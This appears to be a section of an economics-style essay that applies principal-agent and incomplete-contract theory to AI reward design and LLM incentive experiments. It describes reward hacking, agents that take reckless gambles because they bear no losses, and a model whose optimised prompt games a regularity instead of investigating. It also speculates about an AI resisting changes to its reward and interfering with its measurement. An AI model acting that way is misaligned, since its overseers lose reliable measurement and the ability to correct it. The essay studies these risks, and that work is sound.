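That last result seems to conflict with a theory in which the sharpest step is best, but the theory assumes that the designer measures each response's value correctly. In reward hacking, a poor response gets a high score, and a step then gives it the full reward.

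### Agents that do not bear the losses

A stopping rule can bend a reward that the designer meant to be linear. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that stop collecting rewards once their running total reaches zero. In their example, an AI assistant tracks how satisfied a user is, and the user leaves if the total runs out. The total is now 10 and the assistant has one reply left:

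| Reply | Possible changes in satisfaction | True average | Average the assistant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give a very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant cannot lose more than the 10 it has, so it counts both −20 and −100 as −10. It therefore gives the very detailed answer, and the user bears the rest of any loss.

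With a running total of b, the assistant in effect maximises the larger of x and −b. That curve is flat for losses larger than b and has a slope of 1 elsewhere, like a manager's pay under a debt contract, and it encourages gambling for the same reason. In this example, the moderate answer is the best final reply only if the running total is at least 50.

The opposite problem can arise earlier in a conversation, when the assistant still has future rewards to lose. If the rest of the conversation is worth more than about 160, the assistant maximises its reward by asking for more detail, which never drives the user away, even though an answer would help the user more. The same agent can therefore be too cautious at the start and reckless at the end. Jarne Ornia and colleagues derive this for agents that plan perfectly and know the stopping rule, so their result doesn't show how strongly the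 problem affects trained language models.

### Does stated pay change how hard a model works?

In training, the reward changes the model directly, but an offer of money in a prompt can affect its behaviour only through how it has already learned to respond to such text.

The experiment by Belotti and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with four others, which varied whether the prompt mentioned pay per correct answer and whether it told the model to act like a human participant. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Accuracy was already 100% on addition but only 25% on sudoku and 27% on counting zeros, so there was room to improve on those two tasks. However, the experimenters limited every answer to 2,048 tokens and set reasoning effort to high where a model could vary it, so they had largely fixed how hard the models tried, which human participants decide for themselves.

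Money would matter more to a person using these models to earn it. At 25 cents per correct answer, each of the 23 models would have earned more than it cost to run. Someone who chose the best model for each task would have got 93.1% of answers right, compared with 82.5% for the best single model. Pay could therefore improve performance by influencing which model the operator chooses, even if it did not change how the models behave.

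Su's null result is weaker evidence than one would expect from 240 runs. The persuasive prompt told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. Verified success was 90.0% with the neutral prompt and 86.7% with the persuasive one. But nearly all the difficulty was in 15 scheduling tasks, where the small model succeeded 60% of the time with the neutral prompt and 53% with the persuasive one. With so few difficult tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

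Sending valuable tasks to a larger model, checking the results and allowing one retry raised the success rate to 100%, but cost 4.8 times as much. Su calculates that the extra cost would have been justified only if the small model had succeeded less than 21% of the time.

Su also proposes a way to measure responses to incentives. A company changes one thing at a time, such as the bonus or the agent's permissions, on randomly chosen tasks. It then calculates an *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in value per unit of cost divided by the percentage change in whatever it altered. In Su's simulation, the elasticity was 0.04 for an increase in the bonus, too small to distinguish from zero, and about 1 for a cut in permissions. The simulated agent follows formulas that Su chose, so these numbers illustrate the method but are not evidence about real models. The method is useful because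 it would show a company whether its schedule has any effect before it spends time refining the payments.

### Can a model follow a schedule when the payoffs are explicit?

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a game in which one agent can pay to protect another. The game tests language models' ability to choose between two actions whose payoffs they can calculate, which is different from working harder for a promised bonus.

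Each agent has a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only its partner can find out which. To do so, the partner pays a cost k and gives up a local reward of 0.35. In the simplest version, a script plays the other agent, so that helping always leads to team success and not helping always leads to failure. Success is worth 1 to the team, and the tested model receives a share α of it. This is a linear schedule, and a self-interested agent should help only if

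α > 0.35 + k.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine values of k. Three models switched close to the predicted share:

| Model | Average error in the switching share | Helped when it cost them 0.05 | Helped when indifferent | Helped when it earned them 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

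This is surprisingly close to the agent in the theory, including the sharp jump at the switching point. But Opus still helped in 46% of the cases where it lost by helping, and in only 15% of those where the loss was 0.05. It must therefore have helped more often when it had more to lose, which an agent following the schedule would not do.

Two other models had no switching point in the range tested. Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where helping left it worse off, and a larger share made little difference. Muse Spark 1.1 responded more to the share, with its rate of helping differing by 23 percentage points between high and low shares, but it still helped more than half the time at every share tested. Both models identified the choice with the higher payoff every time they were asked, so neither had misunderstood the payoffs. In some of their explanations, the models acknowledged the loss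 but prioritised keeping the other agent safe.

Fable 5 would do useful work that the principal had forgotten to pay for, but she could not use the share to stop it from doing work she no longer wanted.

The same model can also behave differently when the setting changes, so its measured response to pay in one task is a poor guide to its response in another. When two copies of a model played the whole game without a script, Fable 5 helped 56% of the time when helping was free, 6% at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. GPT-5.6 Sol still helped 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30. A selfish agent whose partner is helping should stop helping at a cost of 0.15, since it can benefit from its partner's warning without giving one. The two agents together are better off helping up to a cost of 0.30, so Sol behaved more like a cooperative partner than the selfish agent of the theory.

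Malenfant then rewrote the models' prompts automatically to raise their scores. Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its rate of helping fell from 51% to 0.3%. The unsafe option had always had the highest listed value, so agents using the new prompt could avoid it without anyone investigating. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A schedule that rewards only the final outcome rewards success equally whether the agent investigated or exploited a regularity that may not last.

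### When the agent has the wrong picture of the world

An AI agent may follow a schedule exactly and still disappoint the principal because it is wrong about what its actions will achieve. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who knows the true probabilities and an agent that acts on different ones. Among the schedules that make the agent prefer the desired action under the agent's probabilities, the cheapest is the one with the lowest expected payment under the principal's.

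The running example shows how much this matters. Action 3 really produces an outcome of 7 with probability 5/6. Suppose the agent believes something else about action 3 and is right about the other two. The table gives the cheapest schedule that induces action 3:

| Chance of a 7, as the agent sees it | Payment for a 7 | Principal's true payoff | Agent's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
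| 5/6 (correct) | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.33 | −0.33 |

With the pessimistic agent, the principal is better off inducing action 2 and keeping 3. With the optimistic agent, she keeps more than the entire welfare of 4, because the agent unknowingly works at a loss. A linear schedule limits this slightly, since she would pay the optimistic agent a third of the outcome and keep 4, and the agent would break even.

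Simulations by Yılmaz and colleagues show a similar pattern in tasks with three steps. Across 20 random problems, when the principal's and agent's beliefs differed, the principal promised more in total but paid less and ended up better off than when both had the correct probabilities. She can achieve this by promising large payments for outcomes that the agent wrongly considers likely. A promise to pay for an outcome that never happens costs her nothing. The simulations capped each payment at 2, which limited how much she could promise for such outcomes.

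The principal may not know what the agent believes. In a second set of simulations, she started with about 300 candidate descriptions of the agent's beliefs and updated them after each round. Outcomes follow the true probabilities whatever the agent believes, so she had to learn from the agent's choices, which this version of the problem assumes she can see. With three choices per round, she identified the agent's beliefs within 200 rounds. With one choice per round, she sometimes settled on the wrong candidate, and small errors in the probabilities could lead to large losses. Yılmaz and colleagues offer no guarantee of how fast she learns.

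This principal tries to learn the agent's belief and profit from it, whereas Rosenthal's earlier principal protected herself against any belief the agent might hold. The advantage over a commercial supplier seems short-lived, because a supplier that loses money on every job will eventually notice.

### The reward as an incomplete contract

So far, the outcome has at least been measured. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the deeper problem is what a reward leaves out. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it does not specify what should happen in every situation. In practice, nearly all contracts are incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in AI for most of the reasons:

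| Why contracts are incomplete | Parallel in the design of rewards |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | Unforeseen side effects |
| Drafting more terms is expensive | Engineering more terms is expensive |
| A court could not verify some terms | No known method can teach the system some goals |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The designer expects to revise the reward |

Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same written contract would walk around the vase, because the law, the worker's reputation and ordinary decency add unwritten terms.

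Changing the shape of the schedule would not protect the vase. A share, a bonus and a quadratic all depend only on the number of boxes, which is the same whether or not the vase breaks. The robot's designer faces the earlier problem of unmeasured tasks, but she also doesn't know which task she has failed to measure.

A partial remedy adapts the idea of selling the project to the agent, which for an AI system would mean giving it the designer's full goals. Nobody knows how to do that, but a designer can reward the system for broader results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a program that labels photographs on a social network might also earn rewards for the network's growth and lose them for bad publicity. Offensive labels would then reduce its reward even if nobody had thought to prohibit them. The drawback is that such results are noisy and depend mostly on things other than the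 system's actions.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also ask what happens when the designer wants to change the reward. In a human contract, the original terms determine how much the agent must be offered to accept new ones. A very capable AI system might similarly resist a change that would lower its score under the current reward. The designer might then have to choose the first reward partly for how easily she can replace it. They call this part of their analysis speculative.

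Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the argument to language models. Suppose a model recommends a bar in a place where alcohol is prohibited. Its reward for being helpful probably didn't account for local customs. Stanczak and colleagues want developers to draw on social norms, economic theory and law to fill such gaps, but deliberately leave the technical details to later research.

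The analogy is also strained where their version treats a model that fails to learn the desired behaviour as having rejected the contract. A human agent rejects a contract because another option is better, but a model may fail to learn because the training was too short or the task too hard, and offering it a larger reward would not necessarily help.

### Does the economics carry over?

In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used the principal-agent literature to question some fears about AI. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals slightly different from ours and gradually gain influence. Hanson pointed out that economists have studied diverging goals for decades without finding that hiring more capable agents makes people worse off overall. He argued that anyone who expects AI to be radically different should explain why.

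The *agency rent* is the amount an agent keeps beyond its costs, which is 0.5 in the running example. Competition does not eliminate this rent, even though anyone with the hardware can run another copy of an AI agent, because the agent's action is hidden. The principal should turn down a rival that offers to work for less, since at a lower payment the rival would choose a less productive action. Competition removes the rent only if agents can pay for the job in advance, which limited liability rules out. Well-funded AI companies could pay in advance, but a software agent with no money of its own could not.

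Finding that rents are small would not settle the disagreement, because Christiano was mainly concerned with what AI systems might eventually do with the influence they accumulate, which models of a single job do not cover. For example, an employee could save an ordinary wage and later use it to harm the employer without ever earning an unusual rent.

The standard model also rules out the most serious accidents by assuming that the principal knows every action available to the agent, so a disastrous one cannot surprise her. Carroll's worst-case model allows for unknown actions but assumes that no outcome is worth less than zero to her. If outcomes could be worse than that, giving the agent a share of the outcome would guarantee her very little. An agent that receives a share of any gain but bears none of the losses may accept a small risk of catastrophe. Economists could add catastrophic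 actions to the model, but they would have to assume what those actions are and whether the principal foresees them, which are both disputed.

Very few models have a principal who understands less than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a sophisticated firm that exploits a confused customer. Conclusions also depend heavily on details. In the running example alone, the best schedule changes when the agent can gamble, when it has unknown options and when its beliefs are wrong. Hanson answers such criticism by saying that all theories rest on assumptions and that simple ones, such as supply and demand, are still useful. This is a fair defence of using the models to identify which features of a situation matter, but a weaker one of using them to predict how large the losses from advanced AI will be.

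Enforcement depends on the AI's role. A schedule of payments relies on courts, or at least on both parties wanting to keep doing business. Relying on these is reasonable when the agent is an AI company, but not when it is a system powerful enough to ignore them. A training reward needs no court because the training process applies it automatically. However, the system may learn to interfere with the measurement, and the standard theory assumes that the principal observes the true outcome.
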